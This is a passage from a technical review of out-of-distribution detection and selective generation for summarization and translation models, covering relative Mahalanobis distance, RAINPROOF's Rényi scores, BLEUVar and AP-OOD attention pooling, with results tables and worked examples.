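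The method fits one Gaussian to all inputs, which avoids the problem of fitting one per token. However, the plain input distance had an AUROC of only 0.651 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.974 on Reddit TIFU and 0.995 on SAMSum.

Ren, Fort and colleagues had shown a year earlier, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), that a classifier can have the same weakness on near OOD. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used CIFAR-10 as OOD. The OOD images lay farther out than familiar ones in the 120 directions of the feature space where the training data varied most, but about equally far out in the remaining directions. The squared distance is a sum over all directions, and the remaining ones made up so much of it that they hid the difference.

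Kamoi and Kobayashi had found the reverse when they used house numbers as OOD inputs, with the directions of little variation working best. House numbers look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar pictures. Which directions work best probably depends on how similar the OOD inputs are to the training data.

### Subtracting a background

The 2021 paper proposes a correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian, which describes data in general:

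RMD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ S₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here μ and S are the mean and covariance of the familiar data, and μ₀ and S₀ are those of the background. In a classifier, each class has its own μ, and the background is the whole training set with the labels ignored.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and both Gaussians are centered at (0, 0). The in-distribution data has a variance of 1 in each direction. The background has a variance of 1 along the first direction and 25 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a squared distance of 9 from the in-distribution center.

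- For (3, 0), the background distance is 3²/1 = 9, so the relative distance is 9 − 9 = 0.
- For (0, 3), the background distance is 3²/25 = 0.36, so the relative distance is 9 − 0.36 = 8.64.

The training texts vary as much as texts in general along the first direction, so a value of 3 is unusual in both groups and doesn't help tell them apart. The training texts stay within a narrow range along the second direction, and other texts often fall outside it, so a value of 3 there suggests that the text comes from a different source.

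The subtraction compares probability densities. Apart from a constant, each squared distance is −2 times the logarithm of a Gaussian's density, so the relative distance is high when a text has a much higher density under the background Gaussian than under the one fitted to the training data.

With relative distance, however, a text unlike anything in either collection could pass as normal. The point (30, 0) has a squared distance of 900 from each center, but its relative distance is again 0. This problem would not show up in the test sets of Ren and colleagues, because they all contain ordinary human writing of kinds that are common on the web.

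In the 2021 experiments, the correction helped most when the model had not been fine-tuned. With BERT, a language model, it raised the AUROC for detecting unknown requests to a dialogue system from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known requests, the plain distance already reached 0.979, and the correction made almost no difference. Ren and colleagues suggested that training with labels removes most of the directions that do not help tell inputs apart. A summarizer is trained without such labels and must represent names, places and events, which may be why the correction still helped PEGASUS after fine-tuning.

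A generator also needs a different background, since it has no class labels to ignore. Ren and colleagues treated all the BBC articles as one class and used 10,000 documents from C4, a large web page collection, as the background. For the output version, they had PEGASUS summarize the web pages and used the vectors from those summaries. This requires no human-written summaries of web pages, and the background includes the model's own failures on unfamiliar text.

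They also tried a more direct method, training a logistic regression (a simple classifier) to tell the vectors of BBC articles from those of web pages. Its logit for "web page" is the OOD score. When the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the squared terms in the relative distance cancel, leaving a linear score like this one. In the two-coordinate example, the covariances differ and the centers coincide, so no straight line separates the groups and the classifier would fail.

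On the real texts, it did very well.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input: relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input: binary classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output: plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
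| Output: relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output: binary classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The plain output distance already performed well on both news sets. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because poor summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from reference summaries. The result did not hold up well when Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test. The plain output distance reached only 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail, while perplexity again scored about 0.42.

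The binary classifier had the highest AUROC on CNN/DailyMail, but its scores for news and conversations largely overlapped. The relative distances of the other news sets fell between those of the BBC articles and the far-OOD sets, so this score also measured how unfamiliar a text was.

The score can also show which part of a text is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the score changed. In a Newsroom article with embedded tweets, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it.

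### Choosing which summaries to show

Refusing every OOD text would lose good outputs if the model handles some of those texts well. Ren and colleagues therefore also tested selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and hides those predicted to be poor.

The researchers first needed to know how good the summaries were. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. It fell from 0.474 on BBC articles to 0.226 on CNN/DailyMail. But CNN/DailyMail references are several sentences long, so even a good one-sentence summary gets a low score.

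Ren and colleagues paid people to rate 100 summaries from each of four test sets on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters per summary. The average was 3.5 for BBC articles and 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, so changing the publisher lowered ratings only a little. The average fell to 2.3 for the Reddit stories and 1.9 for SAMSum.

They compared the scores with these ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of summary pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table reverses the signs where necessary, so that a higher value always means a better prediction of quality.

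| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Output binary classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output relative distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
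| Regression on perplexity and both relative distances | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity was a fair guide to the ratings on BBC articles, where the correlation was 0.256, but the correlation fell to 0.068 on SAMSum. With 100 summaries per set, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.07, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The output distance was almost useless on BBC articles and worked best on SAMSum, the opposite of perplexity, so combining the two helps. Ren and colleagues link this difference to two kinds of uncertainty, with perplexity reflecting ambiguity in the task itself and distance reflecting a lack of training data.

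The simpler combination ranks all the texts by each score and adds the two ranks. The other fits a linear regression to ROUGE-1 on a random tenth of the data, which included OOD texts with reference summaries that an operator would rarely have. Adding the ranks requires no reference summaries and did almost as well, at 0.415 against 0.422.

The binary classifier was very good at telling CNN articles from BBC articles, but it predicted summary quality worse than perplexity did. The summaries of CNN articles were nearly as good as the others, so accurately identifying an article's source helps little in deciding whether to show its summary.

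The last column makes some of the scores look better than they are. The input distance had a correlation of 0.336 across all four sets, but close to zero within three of them. Most of the overall correlation came from differences in distance between the sets, some of which had much worse summaries than others. The input distance would therefore help a service that receives both news and chat logs, but would add almost nothing for one that receives only news.

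Ren and colleagues drew quality-abstention curves to show what an operator would gain. They hid a growing share of the summaries, starting with those that had the worst scores, and plotted the average rating of the rest. Suppose four summaries are rated 5, 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. Hiding the worst one raises the average to 3.67, while hiding the best one by mistake lowers it to 2.33. Malinin and Gales had drawn similar curves for translation and speech recognition, but used only automatic measures of quality.

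The combined scores gave the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate. They removed summaries of the Reddit stories and SAMSum conversations first, and very few from the two news sets until they had removed 30% of all summaries.

The system also detected a failure on CNN/DailyMail, where PEGASUS sometimes returned only "All images are copyrighted" as its summary. This happened with a report about a man who fled from police into a creek and another about a potato chip shaped like a skull. The raters gave both summaries the lowest mark, and the combined score ranked both among the three worst CNN/DailyMail summaries. By contrast, the copied caption about the football manager received a 4.

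### The law texts

The translation results show even more clearly that an OOD text and a bad output are different things. The next table lists the test sets from best to worst translation quality, measured by average BLEURT score. BLEURT is a neural network that estimates how good a translation is on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns give AUROCs, with the feature-based scores computed from input vectors. In-distribution sentences held back from training had an average quality of 0.674.

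| Test set | Quality | Perplexity | Plain distance | Relative distance | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| News articles, 2014 | 0.731 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| News comments, test set | 0.671 | 0.494 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| News comments, development set | 0.664 | 0.496 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| Medicine | 0.643 | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
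| Information technology | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| Reddit comments | 0.565 | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |

No method flagged the law texts, but it would be odd to count this as a failure of the detectors, because the translator translated these texts better than any other set, including the held-back sentences. The law texts also share almost as many word sequences with the training data as the held-back sentences do. On a measure of overlap, the law texts scored 7.7 and the held-back sentences 8.3, while no other set scored above 5.1.

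The training data may explain why. The organizers' page for the 2015 translation task lists about 50 million words per language from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The training data also included United Nations documents and text collected from the web. The official documents were only part of the data, but they may have been enough to make legal prose familiar. The detectors did flag that year's French–English test material, which the organizers describe as informal text from user comments.

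Passing the law texts doesn't show that perplexity can identify texts the translator handles well, because perplexity also ranked the medical, technical and subtitle sets as more familiar than the held-back sentences, and the translator did worse on all three.

The model translated the news articles from 2014 better than the held-back sentences, yet the binary classifier separated those articles from in-distribution text with an AUROC of 0.864. Blocking everything the classifier flags at a strict threshold would therefore stop many good translations.

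The relative distance ranks the test sets in roughly the order of their quality, but within a set it is a poor guide to which translations are good. Perplexity is a better guide within a set, with rank correlations between 0.222 and 0.389 across the ten sets. It does not have the same advantage in OOD detection, where it did worse on most of the translation sets than on the Reddit stories and conversations given to the summarizer.

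For selective generation, perplexity worked better than the relative distance until the system withheld about 65% of the translations, after which the distance worked better. The sum of their ranks again outperformed both. Across all sets, the sum had a rank correlation of 0.361 with quality, against 0.286 for perplexity and 0.195 for the relative distance. COMET, a separate neural network trained on human judgments of translations, reached 0.336.

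Ren and colleagues used ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text, as the background, and got similar results with sentences from C4. C4 made the law texts look even more familiar, and the AUROC of the relative distance fell from 0.389 to 0.269.

### A test on other models

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested the plain distance, without subtracting a background, on three other models: BART for summaries, mBART for translation and T5 for question answering. Their work seems independent, since they write that nobody had yet applied such methods to models of this kind.

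They trained BART separately on BBC articles, emails, movie reviews and arguments from debates. For each version, the OOD inputs were the other three collections and a copy of the familiar texts with the words scrambled. Input distance had an AUROC of at least 0.87 in all 16 combinations. Average token probability, which is perplexity in another form, had AUROCs ranging from 0.22 to 0.99. It did worst with the model trained on movie reviews, where emails, debates and news articles all looked more familiar than new movie reviews.

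None of these pairs is as similar as BBC and CNN articles are, so the experiment did not repeat the case where Ren and colleagues found the plain input distance weak.

On question answering, the input distance separated Russian questions from English ones perfectly. When the researchers asked T5 in Russian for the capital of Romania, it returned a meaningless string of Cyrillic letters. One score that combined several versions of the model had an AUROC of 0.02 on the Russian questions, so it ranked nearly all of them as more familiar than the English ones.

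Computing the distance also adds little time. One mBART model took 834 seconds to translate a test set, and the distance added about 152 seconds, or 18%. Five models together took 9,533 seconds.

The translation results were less consistent. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained mBART on two language pairs and gave both versions the same kinds of OOD input. The table compares the AUROC of the average token probability with that of the input distance.

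| OOD input | English–German: probability | English–German: distance | English–Russian: probability | English–Russian: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled words | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| French sentences | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Reddit comments | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The distance won on every English–German row but lost on three of the four English–Russian rows. The drop from 0.87 to 0.74 is substantial, though Vazhentsev and colleagues describe its performance on the French sentences and Reddit comments as slightly lower. A variant that first reduces the number of dimensions reached 1.00 on the transcripts but only 0.63 on the French sentences. The transcripts are a doubtful test because the paper's examples are all in capital letters, which a detector could pick up without any change in subject or style.

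Copying may explain part of the difference. The English–German model returned one of the French sentences unchanged and gave this output a high probability. A model that has learned to write Russian is probably less likely to copy French, because the two languages use different alphabets. That could explain why the probabilities worked better for the Russian model, but not why the distance worked less well. The second result may be due to the amount of training data, which was 62 million sentence pairs for Russian and 5.9 million for German. If the larger collection is also more varied, its Gaussian will be wider, and fewer inputs will fall clearly outside it.

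## Translation models given the wrong language: detection from output probabilities alone

A translation model given a sentence in the wrong language still produces an output. An operator without access to the model's hidden features has to detect the problem from that output and its probabilities. Average token probability is unreliable for this, as tests of mBART on French sentences showed. Darrin and colleagues designed RAINPROOF, presented in 2023, to extract more information from the same probabilities. It detected wrong-language inputs well with small translation models, but much less well with a large multilingual one.

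### Disagreement among ten translations

An earlier method compares several translations of the same sentence. In *Wat zei je?* (Dutch for "What did you say?"), Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) gave Dutch sentences to a model trained on 4.6 million German–English sentence pairs. Dutch and German share enough vocabulary that a Dutch sentence can look like German to someone who speaks neither. The researchers left dropout on, so the model produced ten somewhat different translations of each sentence, and they measured how much these disagreed.

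Their measure uses BLEU, which scores how many word sequences two texts have in common, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. (Researchers often multiply it by 100.) The OOD score, BLEUVar, averages the following quantity over all pairs of translations yᵢ and yⱼ:

[1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ)]²

A pair of translations with a BLEU of 0.6 between them contributes 0.16, and a pair with a BLEU of 0.1 contributes 0.81. One Dutch sentence about debtor countries scored 0.86. Its translations contained strings such as "bankrbankrbankr", and each had different errors.

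Sentence length does not explain the result, since the shortest Dutch sentences averaged a score of 0.48 and the longest German ones averaged 0.28. On a mixture of both languages, BLEUVar separated the two into visible clusters, but the model's own sequence probabilities did not. On German alone, with this much training data, the probabilities worked about as well as BLEUVar. Xiao and colleagues' method has to translate every sentence ten times. They do not report an AUROC.

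### The case against hidden features

Darrin and colleagues wanted a detector that needs only one translation and no internal vectors. They assume the operator can see the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide.

They also argue that the Mahalanobis distance is poorly suited to text generators even when the vectors are available, because it fits a single Gaussian to features that form several clusters. As evidence, they give two plots of the encoder's features, projected onto the two directions in which the features vary most.

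The detector also uses all the other directions, so the plots cannot show how much harm the clusters do.

### Distance from a uniform distribution

The first version of RAINPROOF needs no reference set. At each step, it takes the model's next-token probabilities p and measures how far they are from the uniform distribution u, which gives every token the same probability. It then averages these distances over the output.

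One way to measure this is the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable constant α:

D(p‖u) = 1/(α − 1) × log[Σ pᵢ^α × uᵢ^(1−α)]

The sum runs over all tokens i in the vocabulary. At α = 0.5, the value that Darrin and colleagues recommend, the formula becomes simpler:

D(p‖u) = −2 × log[Σ √(pᵢuᵢ)]

The other measure is the Fisher–Rao distance, which treats the two distributions as points on a curved surface and measures the shortest path between them:

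FR(p, u) = (2/π) × arccos[Σ √(pᵢuᵢ)]

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, so each has a probability of 0.25 in the uniform distribution.

| Next-token probabilities | Rényi divergence | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.97, 0.03, 0, 0 | 1.09 | 0.61 |

At α = 0.5, both formulas contain the same sum, so they always rank single steps in the same order. They can still rank whole sentences differently, because they transform that sum differently before averaging.

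The last two rows have the same MSP, 0.97, and contribute equally to perplexity if the model picks the top token. Their Rényi divergences differ because the divergence also depends on how the remaining 3% of the probability is spread over the other tokens.

This matters much more with a realistic vocabulary. With 60,000 tokens and a top probability of 0.99, the divergence is 10.8 if the remaining 1% all goes to one other token, and 4.5 if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. A model that is almost certain of its next word can therefore get very different scores, depending on how it spreads the remaining probability over thousands of unlikely words.

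Darrin and colleagues found that giving this tail more weight improved detection. They recommend a low α and a softmax temperature of 2, which halves the logits and so moves probability from the top tokens into the tail. They compared these settings on the benchmark's own OOD inputs, so their results may be somewhat better than an operator could expect on unknown ones. However, the Rényi score depended less on the temperature than the MSP or energy scores did.

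### Does a high score mean confidence or uncertainty?

In the four-token example, the score is highest when the model is most confident. But Darrin and colleagues describe the score as the model's average uncertainty, and they flag an input when its score is above a threshold. Their formula and threshold, applied literally, would flag translations the model is confident about and pass those it is uncertain about.

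One of their examples makes even flagging high confidence seem reasonable. A Spanish–English model received a Catalan sentence meaning "Last night we worked until 10 p.m." and returned it unchanged. Malinin and Gales had found that translators often copy foreign sentences with high confidence, and a detector that flags high confidence would catch such copies. However, the example does not include the model's token probabilities or their distance from uniform, so we cannot tell from it whether a detector should flag high or low confidence.

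The correlations with translation quality suggest that the experiments used the opposite sign from the formula. Darrin and colleagues write that, on familiar sentences, a higher likelihood (the average log-probability of the output's tokens) went with better translations. They report a correlation of 0.25 between the likelihood score and BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare a translation with a reference, and a correlation of −0.33 for the Rényi score. If the Rényi score rose with confidence, its correlation should also be positive. The published results therefore probably used scores that were high for flat, uncertain distributions, as the description of the method requires.

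This also suggests another explanation for the reversed inequality in their definition of AUROC, where the in-distribution input has the higher score. The inequality contradicts their threshold rule, but it would be correct for the formula as printed if OOD inputs give flatter distributions.

The same confusion appears in LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty scores that other researchers use. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg* adapts code by Darrin. The formula gives higher numbers to more peaked distributions, but the documentation states that higher values mean more uncertainty.

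*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tests such scores on translations by the language model Mistral 7B. It measures how much quality improves when the most uncertain outputs are withheld, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The Rényi score got −0.14 on French–English and −0.19 on German–English. Token entropy, another measure of how flat the probabilities are, got 0.42 and 0.51. A reversed sign would explain why the Rényi score did worse than random, so these results are weak evidence against the method. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) avoids the problem by negating the Fisher–Rao distance, so that flatter distributions count as more uncertain.

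### Comparing averaged probabilities with a reference set

The second version of RAINPROOF replaces the uniform distribution with distributions from a reference set of familiar sentences. The model translates each sentence, and the detector averages the next-token probabilities over all steps to get one distribution per translation. It does the same for a new input and computes the divergence from each reference distribution. The smallest divergence is the OOD score. Darrin and colleagues call this an information projection.

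Suppose that there are two reference translations, again with four tokens, and that their averaged probabilities are (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). Two new inputs produce translations two tokens long:

- Input A gives (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and then (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01). The average is (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). Its divergence is 0.03 from the first reference and 1.61 from the second, so the score is 0.03.
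- Input B gives (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) and then (0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01). The average is (0.01, 0.49, 0.49, 0.01). Its divergence from each reference is 0.67, so the score is 0.67.

The model is equally confident on both inputs, and the first detector gives both 0.88. The second detector separates them because B combines words that the reference translations do not use together. An averaged distribution is roughly a smoothed word count, so this detector should respond to changes in subject or style even when the model is confident in its word choices.

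It also has no difficulty with clusters, because the score depends only on the nearest reference translation.

But averaging discards information. The distribution (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) could come from two steps that each put nearly all the probability on a different word, as with input A, or from two steps that both split it between the same two words. Darrin and colleagues measured the distance between the averaged distribution and the uniform one, but this did not identify OOD inputs. They suspect that detection depends on the uncertainty at each step and that averaging erases it.

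The second detector is also slower, taking about 90 milliseconds per input, compared with 2 for the first detector and 3 for the Mahalanobis distance. Using more references would make it slower still, but adding them beyond about 1,200 brought little further benefit.

### Results on foreign languages, new subjects and conversations

Darrin and colleagues assembled a benchmark called LOFTER to test the detectors. It includes three kinds of change:

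- **Language:** Translators into English received the wrong source language. The Spanish model received Catalan, Portuguese and French, the German model received Dutch and French, and the Dutch model received Afrikaans.
- **Domain:** The Spanish and German models received parliamentary proceedings and medical documents in the right language.
- **Dialogue:** A chatbot fine-tuned on customer conversations received telephone calls, meetings, small talk and scripted scenes.

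The translators are small models for single language pairs, and their developers published the training data, so it is fairly clear what counts as OOD.

The next table gives the AUROCs. COMET-QE is a neural network that predicts translation quality without a reference translation.

| Detector | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fisher–Rao, from uniform | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
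| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.73 | – |
| Rényi, projection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fisher–Rao, projection | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The Rényi score was best on foreign languages, and its projection version was best on conversations, which fits the example with inputs A and B. The two were almost equal on new subjects.

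The advantage on languages comes mainly from close relatives of Spanish. On Catalan, the Rényi score reached 0.91 and energy 0.77; on Portuguese, they reached 0.95 and 0.79. When the German model received Dutch, as in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the Rényi score reached 1.00, but the simple MSP also reached 0.98 from a single translation, while the likelihood reached only 0.78. The two experiments used different models and sentences, so they don't show whether ten translations would have added anything here.

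All the detectors raised many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the foreign sentences, the Rényi score wrongly flagged 25% of the familiar ones. The projection wrongly flagged 50% of familiar inputs on domain shifts and 52% on conversations. An operator who blocked every flagged conversation at that threshold would turn away about half the legitimate users.

These results only partly support the case against hidden features. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the existing methods on conversations, and it also beat the new reference-free Rényi score. On telephone calls, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the Rényi score. The presence of several clusters evidently did not stop the distance from working there.

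The distance's result on foreign languages is less certain. The summary lists 0.92, but the detailed results for the six language pairs average 0.81, ranging from 0.71 on Catalan to 0.93 on French sentences given to the Spanish model. For the Rényi score, energy and the projections, the averages match the summary, so the 0.92 may be an error. If it is, the distance did worse on foreign languages than the summary suggests.

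Even a figure of 0.81 would not show that clusters were the cause. Darrin and colleagues also tested a detector based on cosine similarity, which needs no single center because it compares an input's features with those of the most similar reference example. In a separate comparison on closely related languages, it had an AUROC of 0.61, against 0.70 for the Mahalanobis distance. If clusters were the main problem, one would expect the cosine method to do better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clusters, because cosine similarity also ignores how widely the features spread in each direction. The experiments used only the plain Mahalanobis distance, without the background correction that improved Ren and colleagues' results.

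The objection about access is stronger. For an operator who does have access, the better choice depends on the task.

### What filtering does to translation quality

An operator may care more about the quality of the translations users see than about detecting OOD inputs. Darrin and colleagues set each threshold to remove about 20% of the familiar sentences and measured the average BLEU score (from 0 to 100) of the remaining translations.

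| Filter | Familiar sentences | OOD sentences | All sentences | OOD sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 | 0% |
| Rényi, from uniform | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 | 62.1% |
| Fisher–Rao, from uniform | 57.1 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 46.1% |
| Likelihood | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 | 44.4% |
| Energy | 56.7 | 31.9 | 52.1 | 32.0% |
| MSP | 52.2 | 26.7 | 46.5 | 38.5% |
| COMET-QE | 54.7 | 32.6 | 49.2 | 20.9% |
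| Rényi, projection | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 | 60.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 53.7 | 31.9 | 50.4 | 61.4% |

The likelihood was one of the weakest OOD detectors, but filtering with it gave the highest average translation quality. It removed fewer OOD sentences than the Rényi score but was better at identifying bad translations of in-distribution sentences. The difference in average quality was small (55.3 against 54.8), though filtering with the likelihood also removed a smaller share of all sentences (25.5% against 31.8%).

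Which score filters better depends on the kind of input. On foreign languages, the Rényi score removed 83.2% of the OOD sentences and raised overall BLEU from 50.1 to 61.6, compared with 59.7 for the likelihood. Removing OOD sentences helped because their translations were very poor, with a BLEU of 18.3. On new subjects, the OOD translations had a BLEU of 43.3, not far below the 46.9 of familiar sentences, so removing them could help much less. The likelihood raised overall BLEU from 46.2 to 50.9, and the Rényi score raised it only to 48.0.

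The medical documents show how a successful detector can make the output worse. The Spanish model translated them about as well as familiar sentences, with a BLEU of 59.4 against 59.6. The Rényi projection correctly flagged 95% of them as coming from a different source, but filtering these out discarded most of the good translations, and the remaining 5% had a BLEU of only 44.5. The German model had a higher BLEU on medical documents than on familiar news, 52.2 against 34.1, although BLEU is not strictly comparable between kinds of text.

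The law texts in Ren and colleagues' experiments raised a similar problem, but the detectors there accepted the well-translated texts, while the detector here was sensitive enough to reject such texts.

Darrin and colleagues treat the MSP as the clearest case of a filter that lowers quality, since it reduced the BLEU of OOD sentences by 4.1 points overall and by 9.9 on new subjects. A simpler explanation may be that the filter removed the most confident translations. It would do so if the paper's definitions were followed literally, because the appendix defines the MSP score as the average top probability, which is high for confident outputs, and the general rule removes inputs with high scores.

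The medical documents support this suspicion. The likelihood filter removed 6% of the Spanish ones and the MSP filter removed 86%, although both scores measure how confident the model is. On new subjects, higher MSP scores also went with better translations of OOD sentences (a correlation of 0.37 with BLEU), so removing the sentences with a low MSP should have raised the average. A filter with the wrong sign would explain all of this, though the published results cannot prove it. The projection and the Mahalanobis distance provide better evidence that accurate detection need not improve the output.

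The results only partly support their claim that, on OOD inputs, the likelihood tends to reject sentences the model handles well, because a high likelihood goes with worse translations. Likelihood correlates negatively with BERTScore (−0.23), but its correlation is 0.06 with BLEU and 0.23 with COMET, and filtering by likelihood raised the BLEU of OOD sentences by 4.2 points.

Few operators would accept losing a fifth of their legitimate requests. With a threshold that passes 99% of familiar sentences, the Rényi score still removed 34.5% of foreign-language sentences, while the likelihood removed 18.4%. Overall BLEU in that test rose by 5.4 points with the Rényi score and by 2.3 with the likelihood. On new subjects, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.4. The Rényi score is therefore most useful where an operator mainly wants to stop text in the wrong language without rejecting many valid requests.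 The improvement also depends on how much foreign text arrives, and these test mixtures probably contain far more than most services would receive.

### Larger and multilingual models

The results were weaker on larger models. In one test, on a translation model that Facebook had entered in a 2019 competition, the Rényi score had an AUROC of 0.72 and the projection 0.74, while the likelihood fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

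Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a large language model that follows instructions in many languages. Its developers did not specifically train it on German, so German served as the OOD language. The researchers used BLOOMZ to translate sentences into English and tried to distinguish the German sentences from those in languages it was trained on.

| Detector | AUROC on BLOOMZ |
|---|---|
| Fisher–Rao, from uniform | 0.50 |
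| Rényi, from uniform | 0.58 |
| Energy | 0.51 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 |
| MSP | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 |
| Rényi, projection | 0.71 |
| Fisher–Rao, projection | 0.70 |

None of the scores without a reference set did much better than guessing. The Rényi score, which reached 0.95 on the small translators, was no better than the MSP. The detectors with a reference set did better, but the Rényi projection still wrongly flagged 80% of the other sentences at the threshold that caught 95% of the German ones.

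BLOOMZ's broad training may be part of the reason. A Spanish–English translator has a narrow range of normal behavior, so Catalan produces unusual probabilities. BLOOMZ handles dozens of languages and probably translates some much less confidently than others, so uncertainty about a German sentence could fall within its normal range. It may also have learned some German from stray text in its training data. Without figures for how well it translated the German sentences, it is unclear whether the detectors missed real failures or passed acceptable translations.

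NLLB is a translation model trained on so many languages that Darrin and colleagues could hardly find one to use as OOD. They instead gave it sentences whose language did not match the source-language label it requires. The likelihood did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for the Rényi score. They explain that the model knew the languages and only the label was wrong, so the sentences were not really OOD.

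## The same summarizer and translator with token features no longer averaged

Ren et al. and Vazhentsev et al. tested feature-based detectors that average a text's token vectors into one vector. In 2026, Hofmann et al. replaced the average with a weighting that the detector learns. They tested it on the same PEGASUS BBC summarizer and on a new English–French translator trained on the same WMT15 data. The new detector missed very few OOD texts on the summarizer but still missed most OOD sentences on the translator. Some of the older detectors also scored very differently on the translator than they had in 2022.

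### What averaging loses

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy case in which every text has two tokens and every token vector has two coordinates. In a normal text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In an abnormal text, one lies near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). No abnormal token is close to a normal one, yet the token vectors in both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

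After averaging, no detector can separate the two kinds, however it measures distance. Darrin and colleagues described a different problem, in which familiar texts form several clumps. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each clump might solve that problem but would not help here.

Many image classifiers also average their features, but over positions in the image instead of tokens. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catalyst* that this averaging also discards useful evidence about OOD images.

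### A separate weighting for each direction

The new method is called AP-OOD, where AP stands for attention pooling. It starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance, written as a sum over D directions, one for each coordinate of the vectors:

d² = (w₁ᵀz̄ − w₁ᵀμ)² + … + (w_Dᵀz̄ − w_Dᵀμ)²

Here z̄ is the average vector of the text and μ is the average over the training texts. Each vector wⱼ can point along one direction of the training data's spread, with length 1 / (the standard deviation in that direction). In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the two vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The point (4, 0) scores (0.5 × 4)² = 4 and the point (0, 2) scores (2 × 2)² = 16, as before.

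AP-OOD then replaces the single average z̄ with a different weighted average for each direction. In direction j, the weight of token s is

exp(β wⱼᵀzₛ) / [exp(β wⱼᵀz₁) + … + exp(β wⱼᵀz_S)]

where z₁ to z_S are the token vectors. Tokens that point the same way as wⱼ count for more, and the constant β controls how much more. The method computes the reference value μ for each direction with the same formula, applied to the tokens of all the training texts at once.

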